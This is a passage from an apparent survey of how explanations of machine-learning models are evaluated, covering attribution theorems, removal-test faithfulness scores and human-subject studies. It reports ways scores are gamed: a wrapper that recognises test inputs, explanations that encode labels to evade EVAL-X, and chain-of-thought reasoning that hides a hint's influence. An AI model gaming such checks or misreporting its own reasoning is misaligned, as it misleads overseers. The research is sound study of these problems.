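Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a different reason why no attribution method works for every question. They show that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the model with a linear one, but over different inputs and with different measures of error. Kernel SHAP switches features on and off, SmoothGrad adds a little noise, and Integrated Gradients scales the whole input up and down.

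Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least the largest error that the best possible linear model would make across all inputs. For example, the line 2x − 1 closely approximates x² near x = 1, but at x = −2 it gives −5 instead of 4, an error of 9. Even the best straight line has an error of at least 2 somewhere between −2 and 2.

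This supports starting from the end-task, because the question determines which inputs matter. An applicant who can change a few features slightly needs an approximation that fits small changes. Han and colleagues also propose a minimum requirement called model recovery. If the model being explained is linear, some setting of the explanation method should return that model exactly. This is a sensible check, but it tests methods on linear models, which hardly need explaining, and a method that passes can still mislead on a nonlinear one.

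### When an explanation carries any information

The quadratic example showed that what someone can learn from an attribution depends on what they already know about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) develop this into a general theory in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They imagine a person who knows the prediction and a class of models that could have produced it, and ask how much the explanation narrows that class. They call an explanation *informative* only if the remaining models are less flexible as a group, so ruling out a few odd models isn't enough. They measure flexibility by how closely the models can fit random labels.

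This definition excludes explanations that merely repeat the prediction. They are perfectly faithful to the model but give the user no new information.

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. A credit applicant's interventional SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for people who share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can give everyone else any individual outputs with the same average without changing the applicant's attributions. The proof assumes continuous features, for which exact matches between people almost never occur. That is a reasonable approximation for income but not for the number of missed payments, so the result may be too pessimistic for some credit data.

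The result holds even for models without interactions if each feature's function can be a deep tree. SHAP correctly measures what the applicant's income contributes in such a model, but the contribution could be very different for someone who earns one dollar more.

SHAP becomes informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth, and gradients do if the user knows that the model's slope is limited and changes slowly. A limit on the slope alone isn't enough, because the slope can still differ greatly between nearby points. Both explanations help only because the user also knows that the model is fairly simple. Günther and colleagues doubt that current explanation methods are suitable for the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act unless companies provide such additional facts. They concede that their definition doesn't measure how much information an explanation contains,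 so an informative explanation might still be of no use to an applicant.

In a follow-up paper, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose that companies attach these facts to each explanation. In their example, a bank tells an applicant to increase her balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years, which assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be acceptable and that being two years older wouldn't matter. She has no way to check either assumption.

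One card, built for a decision tree trained on German credit records, recommends that an applicant open a savings account and save 100 marks. It also states that the advice holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, that housing makes no difference, and that a new job might change the decision. A second card, for medical diagnosis, shows how SHAP values vary between similar patients and whether those values are connected to the prediction, which is possible only if interactions are weak.

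The first card would help an applicant far more than a list of attributions. But its useful parts are direct statements about what the model does over a range of inputs, the kind of fact Bilodeau and colleagues would get by querying the model. If a lender can establish these facts, it is unclear what SHAP values would add for the applicant.

### Models simple enough to read

If explanations are reliable only for simple models, a lender could use a simple model instead. Rudin (2018) argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, before any of these theorems appeared. An explanation simpler than the model has to be wrong for some cases, and if it is wrong for one in ten, a person who doesn't know which ones can't fully trust it for any case.

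Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is just as accurate. A defendant could read the rules, spot a mistake and see what the prediction would have been without it.

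Rudin rejects the usual objection that simple models are less accurate. She argues that they can match complex models on data with meaningful features, such as credit records, if developers prepare the data well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and understanding the models led to larger improvements because it exposed errors in the data. Rudin had never come across a high-stakes problem that required a black box. That is one researcher's long experience, however, and COMPAS may be easy to match because rearrests are hard to predict by any method.

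Rudin would therefore require anyone who wants to use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives to prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the proposal. The rule would probably keep black boxes out of most of these decisions. Companies have little reason to adopt it voluntarily, because it is hard to charge for each prediction from three rules that anyone can copy.

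The proposal is most convincing for tables of meaningful features, such as most of the information on a loan application. Rudin thinks developers can also build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but agrees that interpretability is much harder to define for images. A lender can't use three rules about age and income to replace a model that reads the letters attached to loan applications.

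## Does a higher faithfulness score mean a better explanation?

A lender that keeps a complicated model still has to choose an explanation method for it, and might pick whichever scores highest on a removal test. This makes sense only if higher scores come from better explanations. But Hsia and colleagues raised the scores dramatically without changing the explanations.

### A wrapper that raises the score

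Comprehensiveness (the confidence a model loses without the highlighted words) and sufficiency (the confidence it loses with only those words) both depend on how the model treats fragments of text. Hsia and colleagues trained a second network to detect whether an input is a whole text, only the highlighted words, or the text without them. For a fragment, this detector also predicts the label the model gave the whole text.

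They then wrapped the original model in simple rules. The wrapper passes whole texts to the model as usual. It reports 100% confidence in "positive" if the detector recognises the highlighted words from a positive review, and 0% if the detector recognises the text left after those words are deleted.

In the earlier example, "The plot drags, but the acting is moving and wonderful", highlighting "plot" and "acting" scored worst of the three explanations, with a comprehensiveness of 0.02 and a sufficiency of 0.38. A perfect wrapper would change these scores to 0.90 and −0.10, which are better than the scores that "moving" and "wonderful" get without a wrapper. It would not change the highlighted words or the 0.90 probability the model gives that the whole review is positive.

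Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives a combined score in which the model's confidence on the whole text cancels out:

comprehensiveness − sufficiency = m(r) − m(x without r).

The combined score has a maximum of 1, which a perfect wrapper always reaches. The table shows the scores for Hsia and colleagues' imperfect wrapper on film reviews when the top 10% of words were highlighted.

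| Highlights | Comprehensiveness | With wrapper | Combined score | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

The model classified whole reviews equally well with and without the wrapper. Yet random highlights with the wrapper scored far higher than LIME without it, although they have nothing to do with the model. (Hsia and colleagues print identical figures for random highlights on a second dataset, so one set may be a copying error. But the same thing happened on a third dataset, where wrapped random highlights had a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and LIME alone had 0.31.)

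### Whether the wrapper is a fair test

A defender of removal tests can reply that the wrapper changes the model being explained. Researchers normally use these tests to compare explanation methods on one fixed model, and no honest researcher would add a component just to recognise test inputs. The table's scores for wrapped random highlights and unwrapped LIME come from two different models. On the unwrapped model, LIME scores far higher than random highlights, as it should.

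Hsia and colleagues answer that a benchmark exists to make people try to score well on it. When researchers competed to reduce errors on ImageNet, they had to make real advances in computer vision. Likewise, higher scores on a sound benchmark for explanations should mean better explanations. On film reviews, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness by an average of 0.59 without improving any explanation, so Hsia and colleagues conclude that these scores are unsuitable as benchmarks.

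Both sides have a point, and which one matters more depends on who controls the model. A researcher who compares methods on someone else's model can still learn something from a removal test. A lender that builds its own model and has to report a faithfulness score to a regulator could cheat in this way, much as an attacker can hide discrimination from SHAP. The lender could also do this by accident. If its engineers train hundreds of models and keep the one whose explanations score highest, they may select a model that happens to respond to partial inputs in a way that raises the score.

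### Explanations that give away the answer

Some text models have two parts that developers train together. A selector picks a few words or punctuation marks, and a classifier predicts the label from those alone. The selector could learn to pick a full stop from every film review it considers positive and a comma from every other review. The classifier would then do very well, but a reader would learn nothing about the film from the selected punctuation. Researchers call this *encoding* the label.

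*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test called EVAL-X to detect this encoding. EVAL-X is a separate network that learns to predict the correct label from texts with random words hidden. Because it isn't trained on the selector's encoding, it can't infer the label from a lone comma, so it should be much less accurate than the model on encoded explanations.

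Hsia and colleagues found two easy ways to encode the label without being caught. One counts how much more often each word occurs in positive reviews than in negative ones. When the model predicts "positive", this method highlights the most typically positive words in the review. With ten words highlighted, EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time and the model 92.5%, which is within the 10% drop that Hsia and colleagues allow. With a hundred words, the two were almost equal. (With only one word, EVAL-X fell to 61.5% and exposed the method.)

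The other attack uses EVAL-X itself, trying the words in a review until it finds one from which EVAL-X predicts the desired label. The explanation then needs only that word. An attacker without access to EVAL-X can train four imitations of it and combine their votes. This version escaped detection when the explanations had at least 50 words.

A high EVAL-X score doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the model. EVAL-X measures whether the highlighted words are evidence for the label. "Wonderful" is evidence that a review is positive, so the word-counting method's highlights aren't a meaningless code. But the method would highlight the same words for any model that made the same prediction, even one that judged reviews by their length.

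Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, made the idea precise. An explanation encodes the label if the choice of features helps to predict the label even for someone who already knows the values of those features. Write e(x) for the set of features that the explanation selects, v for one such set, and a for the values of its features. Encoding then means that

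P(y | x_v = a, e(x) = v) ≠ P(y | x_v = a).

One of their examples can be adapted to lending. Suppose a lender looks at three features: whether an applicant is self-employed, has a good tax record, and has a good payslip. Each is independently as likely to be yes as no. The lender's decision matches the tax record 90% of the time for self-employed applicants, and matches the payslip 90% of the time for everyone else. An explanation shows self-employed applicants their tax record and the others their payslip, but never mentions employment status. Someone who knows only that an applicant has a good tax record should estimate a 70% chance of approval. If they learn that the explanation showed the tax record, they should raise the estimate to 90%, because they can now infer that the applicant is self-employed.

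This explanation leaves out a feature that affected the decision, yet ROAR gives it the best possible score because the omitted features no longer help to predict the outcome. Puli and colleagues score explanations with EVAL-X by the average log probability it gives to the correct label, so higher is better. EVAL-X does better than ROAR, since adding employment status to the explanation would raise its score from −0.44 to −0.33. But EVAL-X still ranks the misleading explanation above one that always shows the tax record, and so encodes nothing, which scores −0.61.

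Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But people usually want short explanations, and if a limit on length rules out that score, the highest-scoring explanation within the limit may encode. Their own score, STRIPE-X, is the EVAL-X score minus a penalty for the information that the choice of features reveals.

The researchers tried STRIPE-X on explanations from the language model Llama 3. They gave it short invented reviews and told it to list every word it had relied on for its answer. Some reviews ended with an instruction to reverse the adjectives, so that the word describing the reviewer's day applied to the film instead. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 picked the right adjective but left out the sentence that determined which adjective was right. The explanations scored −2.78, far below the −0.69 for giving both labels equal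 probability.

STRIPE-X uses trained networks to estimate the penalty, and Puli and colleagues warn that errors in these estimates can give an honest explanation a bad score. They suggest designing explanation methods to maximise STRIPE-X, which would also be a good test of whether it stays more reliable under optimisation than EVAL-X did.

### Searching for the highest-scoring explanation

Zhou and Shah (2022) ask in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* why anyone who trusts a faithfulness score would use LIME when a computer could search for the explanation with the highest score. They don't change the model, so the objection to the wrapper doesn't apply to them.

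The words in a 19-word sentence, the average length in their experiments, can be ranked in more than 10¹⁷ ways, too many to try. Their search tries each word as the most important and keeps up to 100 of the best. It then tries every second word for each of these, again keeps the best 100, and continues until it has ranked the whole sentence. On sentences from film reviews, the search reached a combined score of 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, and was slightly faster.

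Zhou and Shah worried about Goodhart's law, so they checked the explanations on four scores that the search had not optimised:

- how often the prediction flips when someone removes the top word
- what share of the words someone must remove, in order of importance, before it flips (lower is better)
- how well the ranking matches the effect of deleting each word on its own
- how steadily the model's confidence rises as words return, from the least important to the most important.

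| Method | Combined score | Flips without top word | Share removed before flip | Match with single deletions | Steady rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.720 | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 | 0.423 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 | 0.342 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 | 0.458 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.481 | 16.9% | 39.6% | 0.369 | 0.468 |
| Single-word deletion | 0.469 | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 | 0.396 |
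| Gradients | 0.218 | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.162 | 0.521 |
| Random | 0.006 | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 | 0.599 |

Optimising one score did not ruin the others. The search came first on one of the four scores and close to the top on another. Single-word deletion matches single deletions perfectly only because both perform the same calculation.

Random rankings did best on the last score, and Zhou and Shah trace this to a flaw in the score. By convention, words that count against the prediction get negative attributions and go at the bottom of the ranking. If the model calls a review positive even though it contains the word "boring", a correct explanation puts "boring" last. The score adds words back from the bottom of the ranking up, so "boring" returns first and confidence falls before it rises. With a random ranking, confidence tends to rise more evenly. Some researchers avoid this problem by ignoring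 words with negative attributions, but then a method could get a perfect score by making every attribution negative except the largest.

All four scores involve deleting or restoring words, so they may share the weaknesses of the score that the search optimised. Zhou and Shah therefore also planted words that determined the label, trained new models on the altered texts, and measured how many of the planted words each method ranked at the top. They ran six versions of this test. The search did better than LIME in one version and worse in two, and both found 79% of the planted words on average across the six. Gradients found 65% and Integrated Gradients 62%, although Integrated Gradients had more than twice the combined score of Gradients.

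The combined score separates good methods from random rankings, which found only about 20% of the planted words. But the search scored higher than LIME without being better overall at finding the planted words. This resembles El-Mhamdi and Hoang's weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing a measure further stops helping but does no harm.

Zhou and Shah recommend their search to practitioners, but they don't think a high score should be the final test. They point out that anyone can guarantee an explanation method the top score by measuring how closely explanations resemble that method's output. They would rather researchers show that an explanation makes a practical difference, for example by helping someone notice that a model relies on a spurious feature.

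### A repaired removal test

The bias that Huang and Chan noticed in soft removal tests can make even random attributions look good. On long film reviews, random attributions came second out of eight methods on soft sufficiency. They scored 0.132, against 0.089 for Integrated Gradients, because the test kept about 80 words on average with random attributions and only 18 with Integrated Gradients.

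To correct this, Huang and Chan raise each method's attributions, which serve as the probabilities of keeping each word, to a power α. If sᵢ is the attribution of word i among m words, and π is the share of words to keep, they solve

(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + sₘ^α) / m = π

for α. They then repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95. With this change, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency on both of the language models they tested.

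The repaired version of comprehensiveness was less convincing, because random attributions still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Either those methods explain the models badly or the test has another fault, and the scores can't show which. Huang and Chan's own method came first on this test for both models, but they acknowledge that its design suits soft tests and may suit ordinary removal tests less well.

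### Scores for written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer a question. The model may have reached its answer in some other way, even though the chain of thought looks like an explanation. Researchers have proposed several tests of whether a chain of thought is faithful, but the tests often give conflicting results.

A popular test adds a hint to the question, such as a professor's opinion about the answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer without mentioning the hint, its reasoning is counted as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that at least 80% of cases failed this test. They then gave the failures a second test, which removes the knowledge in one reasoning step from the model and checks whether its answer changes. For one small Llama model,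 at least half of the failures they could test this way counted as faithful. They argue that reasoning can be incomplete without being false. That is true, but an auditor looking for hidden influences still needs to know about the hint.

Even the hint test gives different results depending on how researchers decide whether the model mentioned the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three procedures to the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning and classified 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of them as faithful. Of twelve models, Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the most generous procedure and seventh under the strictest, which required the hint to be a reason for the answer and not just a mention.

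In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when developers train a model to improve one of these scores. They had three language models write several chains of thought for each question, then trained the models to imitate the highest-scoring ones. In some runs, they also trained the models to avoid the lowest-scoring ones. They then measured the other scores.

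Four of the scores measure how the answer responds when the written reasoning is altered. When Sun and colleagues trained on one of these scores, another of the four improved in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If the scores were unrelated, about 36 of each 72 might have improved by chance, so they are related but not interchangeable. Training a model to react to mistakes in its reasoning made it worse at a test with paraphrased reasoning in 8 of 12 cases, probably because the answer should change when someone inserts a mistake but stay the same when someone only rewords the text.

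Training on the forgetting test worked better, improving the other kinds of score in 24 of 30 comparisons on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions. A developer who has to target one score would therefore do better with the forgetting test, at least for small models answering multiple-choice questions.

*The Reliance Hypothesis (2026)* reports much closer agreement, with correlations of at least 0.67 between three scores. But all three measure the effect of the same changes to the reasoning, so they have fewer ways to disagree. Even close agreement wouldn't prove that the scores are right, because nobody knows the model's real reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow (2026)* checked several scores against outside evidence about which of two models was more faithful. Every score differed clearly between the models, but one was higher for the less faithful model.

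## Do scores predict how well people understand a model?

People may learn nothing from an explanation even if it scores well on several measures of faithfulness. Researchers can test what people have learned by asking them to predict what the model will do. Someone who has understood that a classifier recognises wolves by the snow around them should expect it to mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf. Researchers can then check whether people predict correctly more often when given the higher-scoring explanations.

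### Localisation scores

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested three localisation scores, which compare an explanation with a box drawn around the object. The first checks whether the most strongly highlighted pixel is inside the box. The second divides the overlap between the highlighted region and the box by the total area they cover. The third counts an explanation as correct if that fraction is above one half.

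In one study, 320 people saw photographs with the label a network had chosen and its confidence, and judged whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap from either GradCAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the few pixels that most support the label. For GradCAM on ImageNet, three scores for heatmap quality had correlations of 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15 with people's accuracy. In every other comparison, the correlation was between −0.12 and 0.07. The highest correlation, 0.22, means that the score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

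These figures probably understate the relationship. About 30 people used each kind of heatmap, and each person judged 30 of the 450 photographs, so a typical heatmap received only about two judgements. With so few judgements, chance variation would have made even a good score correlate weakly with the results. Participants could also recognise many of the objects unaided, and they were often right even when the heatmap barely overlapped with the object.

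Methods that lead on localisation scores gave people little help overall. Across all the ImageNet photographs, including some altered to fool the network, people with GradCAM were right 72.6% of the time, against 72.4% for people with no heatmap. Localisation scores can't be calculated for explanations that show similar training photographs, but people who saw three of these with the same label, instead of a heatmap, were right 76.1% of the time.

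In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) got a more favourable result with a task that depends less on recognising the object. They showed 166 technology graduates three photographs from a category, with heatmaps, and asked what percentage of that category the network labelled correctly. With GradCAM and Guided Backprop, people's estimates were more accurate for categories whose heatmaps had more of their weight inside the box. But the study used only twelve categories, so one or two unusual ones could have produced this pattern.

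### Faithfulness scores

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a larger experiment with 1,150 people. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some saw explanations while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests, because an explanation can give away the answer.

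Colin and colleagues define the *utility* of an explanation method after K training images as

utility(K) = accuracy with explanations / accuracy without explanations,

where accuracy is how often people's predictions match the classifier's answers, including its mistakes. The overall utility works out as the average over the three tests. For example, people who had studied GradCAM explanations of a husky and wolf classifier were right 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the time. Those who had seen no explanations managed 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, which average 1.34.

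The wolf classifier relied on the background. A second classifier distinguished two families of leaves that most people can't tell apart, and a third, an ImageNet network, often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the wolves and foxes, half of the images were ones the classifier got wrong, so people who relied only on recognising the animal would have done no better than chance.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
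|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradients times pixel values | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Covering one patch at a time | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

With about 30 people per method, many of these differences could be due to chance. Compared with no explanation, GradCAM clearly helped only with the wolves, and plain gradients only with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes.

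Colin and colleagues then scored each method with a removal test called Deletion, which measures how quickly the classifier's confidence falls as the most important pixels are removed. The scores did not predict how useful a method was, and if anything the relationship was slightly negative. Some of the methods that usually score highest on faithfulness were among the least useful for the wolf and leaf tasks.

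Two measures of what people see were better predictors. One was the complexity of the heatmap, estimated from how far a computer could compress the picture. Simpler heatmaps were more useful for the wolves, but the result for the leaves was inconclusive. The other was how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes looked. The more alike they looked, the less the explanations helped, and this relationship was strong. A heatmap can show that a classifier distinguishes foxes by their ears, but not whether it looks for long ears or pointed ones.

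That is a plausible reason for the failure with the foxes, but the evidence for it comes from comparing only three tasks. Every method had high similarity scores on the foxes and none was useful there, so anything else that made the foxes difficult would produce much the same correlation.

Kares and colleagues also compared people's performance with faithfulness scores. Guided Backprop came first on four of their seven scores, including Deletion, but people estimated the network's accuracy best with GradCAM. Their average error was 18.1 percentage points with GradCAM, 20.3 with Guided Backprop and 21.3 with LIME. Guided Backprop's heatmaps had also hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network. The experiment had no group that worked without heatmaps, so we can't tell whether even GradCAM helped.

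The results for Deletion were less discouraging within each method. People made better estimates for categories with better Deletion scores when they used Guided Backprop or LIME, but the relationship was unclear for GradCAM. For two other faithfulness measures, better scores went with worse estimates in one method each. Better scores on a measure of simplicity went with better estimates for Guided Backprop but worse ones for GradCAM. The statistical tests make these relationships look more certain than they are, because they treat hundreds of estimates as separate evidence even though each score had only twelve values per method.

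### Explanations of known correctness

GradCAM produces large smooth patches, while Integrated Gradients produces scattered dots. If people do better with one of them, the reason could be how the pictures look rather than how faithful they are. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the explanations' appearance constant and varied only their correctness.

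The researchers generated jagged curves of 200 points, each containing a 30-point stretch with an added peak or valley. An imaginary AI system put curves with the peak in class A and those with the valley in class B. Random peaks and valleys of similar size elsewhere made the real one hard to spot. A heatmap marked the stretch that mattered, but in three of the four groups the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. The 200 participants practised on 20 curves, each with its heatmap drawn over it, and learned the right class after every guess. They then classified 20 more curves with heatmaps but no feedback.

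| Heatmap in the right place | Correct predictions | People who could describe the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Since guessing would be right half the time, a heatmap that was 70% correct was almost useless, and making it less accurate hardly mattered. The difference in results between heatmaps that were 85% and 100% correct could be due to chance. The averages also obscure large differences between people. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 80% of their predictions right, while many of the others did about as well as guessing. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the pattern correctly.

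This is better evidence that faithfulness matters than any comparison of existing methods, and it suggests why those comparisons found so little. The methods may have differed too little in faithfulness, or only in a range where the differences don't affect understanding. Deletion may also be a poor measure of faithfulness. In any of these cases, a score could fail to predict understanding even though people need faithful explanations.

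To gain this control, the experiment used a simple rule instead of a real model and defined "correctness" as being in the right place on a curve. A removal score of 0.85 on a loan model has no known equivalent on this scale, so nobody can use the experiment to decide how high a score needs to be.

### A leaderboard score that lost its value

To find evidence of Goodhart's law, researchers need to track a score while people compete on it, so none of these weak correlations is evidence of the law. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) tracked such scores in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, using HotpotQA, a public leaderboard for systems that answer questions from extracts of ten Wikipedia articles. Each system also lists the sentences that support its answer, and the leaderboard compares both with the answers and sentences that people have marked as correct.

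One question asks for the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi. The explanation needs two sentences, one placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari and one giving the Kalahari's area. A system answered correctly, but its explanation listed the first sentence and an irrelevant one about the size of Ghanzi. The explanation scores 0.5 because it included only one of the two required sentences and one of the two it listed was irrelevant. It would have scored the same with the second required sentence instead of the first, although readers could then have checked the area.

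Schuff and colleagues asked 75 crowd workers to rate ten real systems and five artificial ones on, for example, whether an explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct. Most correlations between the leaderboard's scores and these ratings were below 0.5. The answer scores did match people's judgements of whether the answers were correct, but no explanation score matched any particular rating of the explanations.

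The correlation between the main score and the ratings, calculated separately for systems submitted within twelve months of each other, fell from moderately positive in the earlier periods to low or even negative in the later ones. This is Goodhart's law in the strict sense, because the score partly predicted the ratings before developers spent years trying to raise it.

But the evidence is thin. There were only ten real systems, so each period can have included only a few, and only five people rated each system. A correlation can also fall just because later systems are more alike, which leaves smaller differences for the score to detect. Schuff and colleagues call their results initial evidence. The score measures agreement with human-marked sentences, so the decline isn't direct evidence about removal tests.

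### Satisfaction ratings and simulated users

Schuff and colleagues measured what people thought of the explanations, which may differ from what they learned. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested for this difference with a calculator that finds the best age to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. The 189 participants saw the correct answer after each of ten practice cases. One group also received a useful explanation, for example that a person with a long life ahead should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another received an empty one, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money. A third received no explanation.

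In ten further cases without explanations, people who had previously received useful explanations chose ages that were off by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for people who had received empty explanations and 2.9 for those who had received none. But the two groups that received explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI system, with average ratings within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale.

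Useful explanations clearly beat empty ones, but their advantage over no explanation was clear only in bonus pay, which treated all errors of four years or more the same. People rated the useful explanations as somewhat more helpful than the empty ones, though the difference could be due to chance. People who made smaller errors also gave higher helpfulness ratings, so these ratings contained some information about learning. The explanations were handwritten for a pension calculator, which is much easier to explain than a neural network.

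Other experiments also found that ratings are a weak substitute for tests. Kares and colleagues found no difference in satisfaction or trust between their three methods. In the experiment with curves, people given the least accurate heatmaps did little better than guessing, but 37% of them said they understood how the AI system worked. Across all conditions, no rating had a correlation above 0.24 with people's accuracy.

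Ratings are also easy to optimise. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues trained a network to predict how people would rate an explanation, then used it to choose heatmaps. For one photograph, choosing a heatmap by predicted rating alone raised that rating from 4.13 to 4.32, while a faithfulness score fell from 0.098 to 0.033. The new heatmap highlighted some new areas and omitted others. In a second example the faithfulness score hardly changed, so these examples show that faithfulness can fall but not how often it does. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn against optimising for ratings alone.

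Some researchers replace the people in prediction tests with AI models, which cost much less. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model with explanations and another without, then compares how well they predict the behaviour of the model being explained. It uses the difference to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people, citing earlier evidence that the two are correlated. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanations. A predicting model that is good at the task may guess the answer from the input alone, as people did when they recognised the objects in photographs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as judges, so the models' judgements can at least be checked against people's.

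### Faithful explanations that people cannot use

A defender of faithfulness scores can reply that these experiments test people as much as explanations. Colin and colleagues give the extreme example of a list of all a network's numerical settings, which would be entirely faithful but mean nothing to a reader. In the experiment with curves, many people failed with heatmaps that were correct by construction. Their failure does not make the heatmaps wrong, and a better display or some training might have helped.

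This is a good defence of measuring faithfulness, but it doesn't show that Deletion and similar scores measure it well. It also doesn't help a lender that uses the score to choose which explanations to send to applicants, because applicants have to understand them.

The participants were also mostly crowd workers with little reason to try hard. Those in Colin and colleagues' experiment earned $1.40 for five to eight minutes and studied only fifteen images. Recruiting experts may not change the result, though. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their test with eleven machine learning researchers, who were right 68.0% of the time with GradCAM and 76.7% with similar photographs, although the group was too small to be conclusive.

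The image experiments all used older networks, including the 2025 experiment, and none of the studies used loan applications. People can see whether a photograph shows a wolf, but few can predict a loan model's output from twenty figures about an applicant. They might therefore depend more on a faithful explanation of a loan model, or be less able to follow one. A credit officer would also have months to learn to read one kind of explanation, while the participants in these experiments had less than an hour.

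## Do explanations improve people's decisions?

A credit officer could learn to predict everything a lender's model will do and still not know when the model is wrong. To decide well, the officer has to accept the model's correct predictions and overrule its wrong ones. An explanation that makes the officer more likely to accept correct and wrong predictions alike may not improve lending decisions.

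### A meta-analysis of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to measure how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well people did with the system's help. A search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These reported 106 experiments, which gave 370 effect sizes because many experiments had several conditions or measures.

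People working with AI did better than people working alone, with an effect size of 0.64. But they did worse, by 0.23, than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. An effect size here is the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores vary from person to person. If people's accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points, an effect size of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

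Explanations made almost no difference to either result. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.62 in the 142 comparisons with explanations and by 0.65 in the 228 without. Compared with either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better, the combination scored −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. The effect of explanations was not statistically significant in either case. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work.

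This is good evidence that adding an explanation isn't a dependable way to improve decisions. It is weaker evidence about any particular explanation, because the analysis recorded only whether people saw an explanation, not its type or accuracy. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in ways that hid a benefit. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that explanations work better with some kinds of AI than others, but they had too few experiments to check.

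Whether the person or the AI system was better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but did worse than the system alone by 0.54 when the system was better. In an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, for example, people working alone identified birds correctly 81% of the time and an AI system 73%, but together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the system 73%, and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, the people who most need explanations to help them decide when to trust the AI are also the least able to judge those explanations.

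### More trust in right and wrong advice

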